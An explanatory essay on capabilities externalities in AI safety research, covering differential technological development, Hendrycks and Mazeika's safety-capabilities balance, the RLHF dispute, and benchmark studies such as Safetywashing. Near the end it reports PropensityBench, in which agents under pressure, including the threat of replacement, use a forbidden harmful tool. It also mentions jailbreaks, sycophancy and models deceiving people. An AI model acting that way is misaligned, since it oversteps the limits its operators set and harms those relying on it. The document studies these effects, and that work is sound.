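# Measuring capabilities externalities: how to tell AI safety progress from general AI progress

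## What capabilities externalities are and why they matter

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that AI systems can cause by accident, through misuse, or by pursuing goals their developers never intended. Much of this research alters the models themselves, for instance by changing how developers train them. A training method that makes a model less likely to give harmful answers may also make it better at programming or planning, and a model that plans better can do more damage if someone misuses it or its developers lose control of it.

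In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) named this second effect a "capabilities externality". (An x-risk, or existential risk, could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.) In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, as when smoke from a factory drifts over the neighbours. Researchers who publish a safety method get credit for the safety result, but the method's effect on general AI capabilities falls on everyone. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure the effects on both safety and general capabilities. Their request builds on an older idea from the study of dangerous technologies that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive.

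### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out that idea twenty years earlier. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) first argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent people from developing it, because the world contains many independent powers and surveillance is limited. An imperfect ban may be good enough for some technologies. For example, the ozone layer can survive a few manufacturers breaking the rules on ozone-destroying chemicals. But a ban on tiny robots that copy themselves in the natural environment would have to hold every time, since a single breach could end humanity.

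People can still influence, to some degree, how fast different technologies develop and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom used the term differential technological development for the strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and better diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean deploying defences before many independent powers acquire the means of attack, because a secret is very hard to contain once many people share it.

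Bostrom treated a development as neutral for security if it advanced attack and defence equally, unless a country "we identify as responsible" made it. It is not obvious where AI belongs in this scheme. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth getting early. It could advise on policy, and it could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences against them. Bostrom thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence itself at some point anyway. Two people can therefore accept differential technological development and still disagree about whether faster AI progress is good, because applying the strategy requires first judging which technologies protect and which endanger.

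Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a more general tool for governments, research funders and companies. Their model case is climate change, where the push for low-emission technologies shows how timing can reduce a harm. They look at a whole portfolio of technologies and ask how each one affects a specific risk, which gives four categories:

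- Risk-increasing technologies are the ones it may pay to delay or halt.
- Safety technologies modify a risky technology so that it does less harm. Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives the example of equipment that captures carbon from a fossil-fuel power plant.
- Defensive technologies protect people while leaving the risky technology as it is, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
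- Substitute technologies do the same job at lower risk, as a wind farm can for a coal plant.

The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can also change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable", and they present the approach as one lens among several for governing innovation. They name AI as a field where it may be particularly promising. Measuring a capabilities externality can be seen as an attempt to foresee the effects of a single research method.

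How much to rely on slowing risky technologies depends on how well restrictions work. Sandberg reviews many historical attempts in *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter that draws on the same research. Bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties have a say. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, because code spreads easily. A 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has fared better, and interest in such weapons appears to be low. None of the bans was completely effective. Advanced AI has features from both lists. Training the largest models takes huge data centres that are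 hard to hide, but the commercial and military incentives are strong and many companies and countries are involved. Sandberg accepts that slowing risky technologies can be important, but thinks that ways of speeding up protective ones deserve more investigation.

### Safety and capability in the same model

A single change to an AI model can be both protective and dangerous, whereas a vaccine and a virus are separate things, and a funder can pay for one without paying for the other. Hendrycks and Mazeika address this difficulty and introduce a small vocabulary for it.

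They use *general capabilities* to mean things such as a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems, and its ability to make sequences of decisions in typical environments. The definition says "typical" because the no free lunch theorem, a result in learning theory, implies that no algorithm beats any other when their performance is averaged over every task that mathematics can define. The definition therefore covers the kinds of task that people actually set.

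A *capabilities externality* is an increase in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate it with three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants to raise its score on some measure of safety. One approach produces model B, which is safer by that measure and about as capable as A. Another produces model C, which also scores better on safety but is more capable than A. The extra capability of C over A is the externality, even if the researcher cared only about safety.

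The *safety-capabilities balance* is how far safety has advanced relative to general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika also call it a safety-capabilities ratio, "so to speak". The ratio is figurative because safety and capabilities have no common unit. Model B improves the balance, but Model C, as they draw it, does not, because its safety has risen only in step with its capabilities.

More capable models often score better on safety tests without any special effort, so the relevant measure is *differential safety progress*, the improvement in safety beyond what greater general capabilities alone would have brought. Suppose a new method makes a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably, but any equally capable model would have refused them just as reliably. Users benefit from this improvement, but it is not differential.

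Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that safety researchers improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which allows some externality as long as safety gains more. As a more cautious standard, they suggest that safety research avoid capabilities externalities altogether. A method that improves safety a great deal and capabilities slightly would meet only the first standard.

### Why a better safety score may not mean lower risk

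One reason to measure capabilities externalities is that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more intelligent model can avoid failures more easily, but it can also act destructively more easily, and people with bad intentions can get more out of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on the philosophical distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest, kind or averse to power. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of an AI safety textbook, gives the example of language models. More capable ones are better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers, but the same reasoning ability might make them better at deceiving people.

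If that is right, added capability has a mixed effect on risk, so when a method also raises capabilities, a better safety score does not by itself show that risk has fallen. It would show this if everything else stayed the same.

An equation that Hendrycks and Mazeika take from general risk analysis helps to make this concrete:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

For a car crash, driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. The multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact, but suppose the factors really were multiplied, and a training method halved an AI system's vulnerability to attackers while making the system so much more capable that each successful attack did twice the damage. The risk would be unchanged, even though a test of resistance to attack would show a large improvement.

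A mixed effect can still be good on balance, and this argument doesn't establish whether a particular gain in capability makes the world safer or more dangerous. But a safety score alone is incomplete evidence, because it leaves out the effect on capabilities, which could cancel the benefit. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to report both.

### How work on capabilities can improve safety

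Research that nobody thinks of as safety research can also make models safer, and Hendrycks and Mazeika give several examples. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large, general body of data before developers adapt it to particular tasks, makes models more accurate and easier to extend to new uses. It also improves several measures of robustness (how well a model copes with attacks and unusual inputs) and monitoring (how well people can detect that something is wrong). Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of data that no human has labelled, has similar benefits for robustness and monitoring.

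Two further examples concern AI agents, which are systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent with a better world model, or internal picture of how its surroundings work, is more capable in general. It may also cause fewer unintended consequences because it can better predict the effects of its actions. An agent that plans over a longer time horizon can reach more difficult goals, and it might also act more prudently and avoid steps that it cannot undo. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite earlier experiments for pretraining and self-supervised learning, but they offer only plausible reasoning for world models and planning horizons. An agent that foresees consequences well is also better at causing harm, if that is its aim.

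Because of this overlap, a research project's label is a poor guide to its effects. Work with a safety goal can raise capabilities. For example, training models on human ratings (RLHF) can make them more capable when raters prefer smarter models, and a project to make models more truthful can mostly make them more accurate. Researchers can also easily present a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety, which is called "safetywashing", without meaning to mislead anyone.

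Hendrycks and Mazeika say that capabilities are not bad in themselves. They expect that greater capabilities "will eventually be necessary for helping humanity reach its full potential", and they call a "safety vs. capabilities" framing counterproductive. They would rather safety and capabilities researchers work together, much as information security specialists do with other software engineers.

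This attitude shapes what they take from Bostrom, whose 2002 paper they cite when they write of improving safety "differentially". They adopt only the idea of speeding up protection. Other researchers will go on advancing general capabilities, but safety researchers can improve the balance by making safety advance faster. They advise safety researchers to avoid adding to general progress through capabilities externalities, without asking anyone else to slow down.

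Slowing capabilities became an active proposal in July 2026, when employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter has signatures from 1,386 of these employees. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects a stop or a pause but calls for slowing down enough to proceed safely, and includes speed limits among five principles for legislation.

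## Testing whether a research method improves safety more than capabilities

In a 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers first measure how much their method advances a specific safety goal, such as resistance to attack, and then measure whether it can also raise general capabilities. No single test covers these capabilities, so researchers use tests whose scores tend to rise with them. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or the score an agent earns in Atari video games.

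If a method raises both the safety score and the capability score, researchers still don't know whether safety rose by more than the extra capability would explain. To find out, they can compare their model's safety score with the usual score of equally capable models that nobody has altered for safety.

### The anomaly detection example

The paper's example is anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs unlike those a model saw in training. A model trained only to tell dog breeds apart should flag a photograph of a lorry instead of naming the closest breed.

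An anomaly detector scores each input by how unusual it seems. Researchers often judge detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of anomalies the detector catches against the share of normal inputs that set off a false alarm, for every alarm threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. Suppose two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The anomaly has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

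Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted anomaly detection performance (AUROC) against ImageNet accuracy for a range of image models. The more accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies, even though nobody had designed them for it. One method in the plot improves detection only by moving a model along this trend, so the model is no safer than its accuracy would predict. But a method can also improve detection without adding much accuracy, which puts the model above the trend.

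Greater accuracy alone would not solve the problem. If the trend continued in a straight line, a model with perfect accuracy would reach an AUROC of only about 88%. Given a normal input and an anomaly, it would still rate the normal input as stranger roughly one time in eight.

The calculation is easy to follow with invented numbers. Suppose the trend across ordinary models is

AUROC = 48 + 0.4 × accuracy

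with both in percent. Model A is the starting point, and the other four are attempts to improve on it.

| Model (invented) | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC predicted by the trend | Distance from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| B | 75 | 83 | 78 | +5 |
| C | 85 | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| D | 80 | 84 | 80 | +4 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 76 | +4 |

Model C's AUROC is 4 points higher than A's, but any ordinary model with an accuracy of 85 would have done as well, so none of the gain is differential safety progress. A paper that reported only AUROC would make the gain look like a success. Model B's AUROC is 5 points above the trend, and B is no more accurate than A.

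Model D has the highest AUROC, 4 points above the trend, but it is also 5 points more accurate than A. It would satisfy a researcher who wants safety to advance faster than capabilities, but not one who wants to avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

### Why the safety-capabilities ratio is not a formula

Hendrycks and Mazeika give no formula for their "safety-capabilities ratio". The obvious one is the gain in safety divided by the gain in capabilities. This gives 0.4 (4/10) for model C and 1.2 (6/5) for model D, which sensibly ranks D above C.

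For model B, however, the formula requires dividing by zero, even though B is the kind of model the ratio should favour. Small measurement errors can also change the ratio's sign. A measured accuracy of 75.1 would give B a ratio of 50, while 74.9 would give −50.

The formula also fails when capability falls. Model E gained 2 points of AUROC and lost 5 points of accuracy, so its ratio is −0.4. A model that lost 2 points of AUROC and gained 5 points of accuracy would have the same ratio, although it would be less safe and more capable.

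Dividing the scores instead of the changes does not help either. A weak model with an accuracy of 40 and an AUROC of 64 lies on the trend, but its ratio of 1.6 is well above B's 1.11.

Distance from the trend avoids these problems but leaves open how much a capabilities externality should count against a method, since D and E are equally far above the line. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF (training on human ratings), has suggested subtracting X times the acceleration of AI from the safety progress, where X is the rate at which one trades safety against speed. He would prefer ten units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress to one unit of safety progress with none, if each unit takes similar work. The second option would score higher on a ratio, however small its benefit. With subtraction, the first option scores higher whenever X is below 9, if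 a unit of capabilities progress counts as a unit of acceleration.

Nobody knows the right value of X. Hendrycks has replied that the balance may be the right standard for judging outcomes and still be a bad rule for making decisions. He thinks researchers should aim for minimal externalities, given the uncertainty, the competition between companies and people's tendency to reason towards what they want. The concern about motivated reasoning is reasonable, because a researcher who has already built a method like D has a motive to choose a low X.

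### Questions for researchers and funders

Some research does not produce a model that anyone can place on a chart. Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote an "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire for researchers to assess how their own work affects existential risk. Questions 9 to 14 deal with safety and capabilities. Question 9 is about how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and question 10 is about how it might speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer. Researchers answer both in writing. The other four are boxes to tick if the work:

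- advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on (question 11);
- helps with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions (question 12);
- concerns a skill that general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts in people (question 13);
- improves safety along with, or as a result of, other advances in capabilities or in the study of AI (question 14).

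A tick is evidence against the work, but it isn't decisive.

One of their completed sheets covers a well-known paper on adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to cause as much error as possible so that it learns to withstand such attacks. For question 9, they write that the method clearly improves the balance between safety and capabilities, because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images and makes training take considerably more compute. For question 10, they mention that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. They still leave all four boxes empty because they consider that improvement a one-off and it was not part of the paper.

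That reading is generous, because their second measurement concerns whether a method *can be used* to increase general capabilities, and the work on language models suggests that this one can. The sheet also shows the disadvantage of a method that lowers capabilities. Most image classifiers in real use do without adversarial training because of its drawbacks, and a safety method does little good if nobody adopts it.

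Funders can apply a similar test before the research begins. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, invited proposals for a $20 million programme of safety research. The solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), ruled out proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety". It gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a metric.

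The forum post *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research* announced the programme and described this clause as excluding research with high capabilities externalities. A commenter correctly objected that the clause is narrower than that. It concerns where the safety gain comes from, so it would exclude model C, whose whole safety gain comes from accuracy, but probably not model D, which gained both accuracy and some safety beyond the trend. Nor does it clearly exclude the commenter's two examples, which were research that makes a model more aware of its own situation and tools for understanding models that turn out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety.

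NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so adversarial training would probably have been ineligible anyway, for reasons unrelated to capabilities.

### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF is the hardest case for the advice to avoid externalities. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers worried about AI risk did much of the early work. The method has obvious externalities by the standards of the x-risk sheet, which lists both helpfulness and carrying out instructions under question 12.

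In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended this work, which was done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to evaluate what a model does, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train it towards actions they rate highly. RLHF, the basic version of this approach, will probably fail in some situations, for instance when people cannot tell whether an action is good. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, are meant to fix this, but they use the same technical ingredients. Christiano thinks it is difficult to make progress on the harder problems until someone has built the basic version and seen how it fails.

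Christiano gave several answers to the charge that RLHF sped up AI. He argued that RLHF was not very important commercially at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it once it became important. He also argued that safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities should be small, because they are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up. Finally, he argued that avoiding RLHF might only postpone progress, because people would underestimate what AI can do and then catch up abruptly when they noticed. In a footnote added much later, he guessed "wildly" that this early work on RLHF and language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

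The post appeared in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented that the timing made the argument hard to believe. Habryka thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier language model GPT-3, and that it accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

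Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant, was easy for anyone to try, and came out before the public had noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. Habryka disagreed, and a few weeks later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved erratically in public. Habryka thought that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was not commercially viable. This would be good evidence for RLHF's importance, but Habryka was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

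Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano found that plausible, and estimated that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are rough guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share would be smaller.

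They differed more over whether someone else would have done the work. The forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Christiano's argument as an example of dangerous reasoning, and argues that a merely plausible case for advancing capabilities isn't enough. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same argument, Christiano's work did no good either if others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, still matters. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well, since getting RLHF a year early would give companies an extra year to sell it as well as giving safety researchers an extra year to study it.

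Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and called practical alignment work in general "extremely accelerationist". Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that making models behave well speeds up the whole field because it makes them more attractive to customers, investors and governments. In Nielsen's example, AI would have stayed a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages within a day of its release in 2016. Nielsen does not conclude that people should stop this work, since it may be the only way to learn how to build safe systems. This leaves anyone who takes the risk seriously with a dilemma.

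### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Christiano defended capability gains that come as a side effect. Some researchers go further and argue for advancing capabilities on purpose, because they think certain long-term safety problems can only be studied in models that reason well. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that this is neither clearly beneficial nor necessary. They argue that researchers can work on plenty of neglected safety problems now, and that because many other people are already advancing capabilities, safety researchers can study stronger models when they arrive. Hendrycks has allowed that the answer might change if safety research became impossible without further capability gains.

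Christiano's own experience gives this reply some support. Christiano expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with fairly small language models, but underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF did not work well until after GPT-3. Christiano considers this the best argument that the early work had little benefit, since researchers could have spent those years on methods suited to smaller models.

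Christiano is also fairly sympathetic to the view that safety researchers shouldn't build bigger models just to study them sooner, since most of that work can wait. But a permanent rule against research with externalities would keep safety researchers from ever working on some problems, and he thinks the small delay in AI progress wouldn't justify that.

Hendrycks and Mazeika consider two other objections. Some companies might argue that they should race ahead because they have the best motives. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any company could reliably keep a large lead, and think the resources might reduce risk more if they went to safety research. Others worry that safety work will create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this as a future danger, but in 2022 they thought the more obvious problem was that many companies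 had no credible safety effort.

### Effects that the two measurements miss

Much of the RLHF dispute is about things that the two measurements would not detect. OpenAI released two versions of a GPT-3.5 model that allow a rough comparison. It trained text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them on similar tasks. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so the comparison isn't clean. But if it is roughly right, a researcher who followed the 2022 procedure would have reported a small capabilities externality for RLHF. Habryka could accept that result and still believe that RLHF had moved billions of dollars, because a small difference in average test scores can accompany a large difference in a company's willingness to release a product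 under its own name.

Hendrycks explicitly distinguishes general capabilities from commercial value. Companies are more likely to deploy a system that people consider safe, so even a method like B could speed up AI somewhat, but Hendrycks expects this effect to be very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. RLHF is an awkward case for this view, because Hendrycks has also said that an OpenAI alignment team's work on InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with RLHF, made ChatGPT arrive much sooner and brought many billions of dollars into AI. Some of that may be due to greater general capabilities, which the second measurement would detect. The rest is commercial, and estimating it would require studying customers and investors.

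A test of a finished model also cannot show when someone else would have invented the method, which was the main point of Christiano's defence, and it cannot measure the benefits to later research. If RLHF turns out to be a necessary step towards debate or some better method, most of its value for safety will appear in other people's models, years after the original measurements.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it gives to whoever has it, including the power to create other dangerous technologies, and not only the possibility that it escapes control. If so, a model could score perfectly on obedience and still be dangerous in the wrong hands. With obedience as the safety metric, higher scores would be counted as progress even when the people giving the orders are the threat.

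## Testing whether a safety benchmark measures general capabilities

Some safety scores go up whenever a model becomes more capable, so a company can improve its score by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how many common safety benchmarks have this problem.

### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

The calculation needs one number for each model's general capabilities. Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, and scored them on 12 capability tests. The tests cover general knowledge, medicine, mathematics, logic and common sense. The rest of the method has three steps:

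1. Standardise the scores on each test, so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A test with a wide spread of marks then counts no more than one with a narrow spread.
2. Find the weighted sum of the 12 standardised scores that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Its value for a model is that model's capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score, rank them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The result is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

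The capabilities scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. They are relative, so they can only be used to compare models within the same set.

A single number is a reasonable summary of the 12 capability tests, because the first principal component captured 70.8% of the variance in their scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would capture only a twelfth of the variance, or about 8%. If every pair of tests had the same correlation r, it would capture (1 + 11r)/12, which is 70% at the tests' average correlation of 0.675.

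In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that summarises the study, a co-author explained that the first principal component gives more weight to tests that separate the models better. The co-author suspected that a plain average would produce very similar results.

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models. When there are no ties, the formula is

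ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here are five invented models and two invented safety benchmarks, P and Q. Rank 1 is the lowest score and rank 5 the highest.

| Model (invented) | Capability rank | Rank on P | d² for P | Rank on Q | d² for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
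| X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 26 |

With five models, n(n² − 1) is 120. Benchmark P has a correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, because it ranks the models in order of capability except that the top two are swapped. Benchmark Q has a correlation of 1 − 156/120 = −0.3, mostly because the least capable model gets the best safety score.

Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%, and call anything below 40% low. As examples of high correlations, they give the 67.5% average between capability tests and the 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. These comparisons are slightly too lenient, because a single test usually correlates better with a combined score than with another single test. The 12 capability tests correlated at 61.5% to 89.7% with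 the capabilities score they helped produce, and that range is a fairer standard for calling a safety benchmark a capability test.

### The results for 2024 models

Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models tend to look safer, and a negative one that they tend to look less safe. These are some of the results for chat models:

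| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
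| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike, for instance when awarding a scholarship | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capabilities. QuALITY correlated more highly than ten of the 12 capability tests did. QuALITY and GPQA count as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check.

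The results were similar for training compute, which had a correlation of 83.1% with TruthfulQA and 79.8% with MT-Bench across the 21 chat models with available estimates.

WMDP consists of questions about hazardous subjects, and a model loses marks for answering them correctly. Its scores correlate with general capabilities almost as strongly as QuALITY's do, but negatively. A company cannot improve this score by making a model more capable, so Ren and colleagues reasonably conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing. The result also shows why a rising TruthfulQA score is poor evidence that overall risk is falling, since the models that did best at avoiding misconceptions on TruthfulQA also tended to know the most about biological weapons.

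Benchmarks with similar aims often had very different correlations with general capabilities. ANLI, an adversarial robustness test built from questions that had fooled earlier language models, had a correlation of 81.5%, while a test using an automated attack that searches for text to break a model's refusals had a correlation of −28.4%. For image models, the correlation was 97.9% on a collection of naturally difficult photographs and −41.8% on images with small, deliberately computed changes.

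The high correlations are more certain than the low ones. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 33% would be consistent with a true value from slightly below zero to above 60%, whereas one of 89% would imply a true value of at least 70% or so. But the 26 models weren't independent, since eight of them were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. Small sets of models can easily give misleading correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models, but +0.02 across 18.

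### How safetywashing happens

A benchmark like TruthfulQA makes it easy to present a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety. This is called safetywashing, a term older than the 2024 study. Scholl (2022) proposed it in a forum post, also titled *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look more environmentally friendly than they are. Scholl's example was an oil company that spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. Scholl expected more people to misrepresent their projects as helpful to AI alignment as the field attracted more money and attention. One forum commenter remembered hearing the word often in AI ethics circles in 2018, so Scholl may have popularised it rather than invented it.

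Some people hear the word as an accusation of bad faith. Ren and colleagues use it whether or not anyone intends to mislead, and they describe three ways it can arise:

- People assume that work is relevant to safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.
- Companies report safety scores that rise with capabilities because they want to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching.
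- Researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to appeal to funders.

These explanations are plausible, but the study does not measure how common any of them is. Its clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In the ambiguous version, the passage does not contain enough information to answer the question, and a biased model relies on a stereotype to answer. The disambiguated version largely tests reading comprehension because the passage gives the answer. The capabilities correlation was −37.3% for the ambiguous version and 76.8% for the disambiguated version.

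The BBQ paper clearly presented the disambiguated version as a point of comparison, yet Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric for its Gemma models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy still resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests.

### PropensityBench and newer models

The correlations in the 2024 study are dated, and they come from openly available models that were behind the best even then. When Ren and colleagues added OpenAI's GPT-4o to a reduced version of the analysis, its capabilities score was clearly above all the others. They did not claim that the correlations would last. TruthfulQA scores became more closely related to scale as models improved, and *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* calls it a reasonable prediction that the same will happen with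 sycophancy.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what 12 newer models would do with a dangerous capability, whether or not they already had it. In each scenario, an AI agent gets a task and two tools, each supposedly able to complete it. One tool is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and explain what harm it would do.

The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent receives up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure, for example from a deadline, financial losses or the threat of replacement. A model's PropensityScore is the percentage of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point.

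The scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average of 46.9%. Sehwag and colleagues compared them with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They found a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, of only about 0.10 between rating and safety. They conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from the propensity for harm.

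That claim is too strong for a sample of 12 models, since a measured correlation of 0.10 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The capability measure is also imperfect, as the same website's ratings had a 62.1% correlation with the capabilities score in the 2024 study. But the results are good evidence that a highly capable model can be unsafe under pressure, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and had the worst PropensityScore.

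Scores seem to have depended more on the developer than on the rating. OpenAI's four models scored between 10.5% and 46.1%, and Google's three between 68.0% and 79.0%. This suggests that much of the variation comes from safety training or something else that differs between companies.

PropensityBench also supports a distinction that Ren and colleagues cautiously suggested, between knowing what is right and tending to do it. ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, had a correlation of 82.2% with general capabilities, while the correlation for MACHIAVELLI, which tests how agents behave in text-based adventure games, was −49.9%. When Sehwag and colleagues asked their 12 models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered correctly more than 99% of the time on average, so nearly all of them would have received full marks on a test of that knowledge.

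### What a correlation across models leaves open

A capabilities correlation describes the default trend in a particular set of models, not the effect of any one method. As with anomaly detection, a method can still make a model score above the trend. A researcher who improves a model's TruthfulQA score without making it more capable may have made progress on safety, despite the benchmark's correlation of 81.2%. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, since a benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

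The correlation also depends on how developers trained the models. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, which could produce a positive correlation even if capability itself did not improve safety. If developers of future models remove dangerous knowledge, WMDP's correlation could become positive. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with more safety training.

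One of the study's authors largely agreed, and thought the method made most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques. The study's results support the objection. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −79.2% with general capabilities among base models, which have not had chat training, but only −31.4% among chat models. For the ambiguous version of BBQ, the correlation was 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models.

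GPQA's 77.7% correlation shows that more capable models answer its questions better on their own. This isn't enough to support the criticism of scalable oversight, because an oversight experiment can use the same questions to measure how much a procedure helps people get correct answers from an AI system. Suppose non-experts answer 35% of the questions correctly alone and 55% with help from a system whose answers they cannot check directly. If a new procedure for questioning the same system raises this to 65%, the extra ten points come from the procedure, because the system has not changed.

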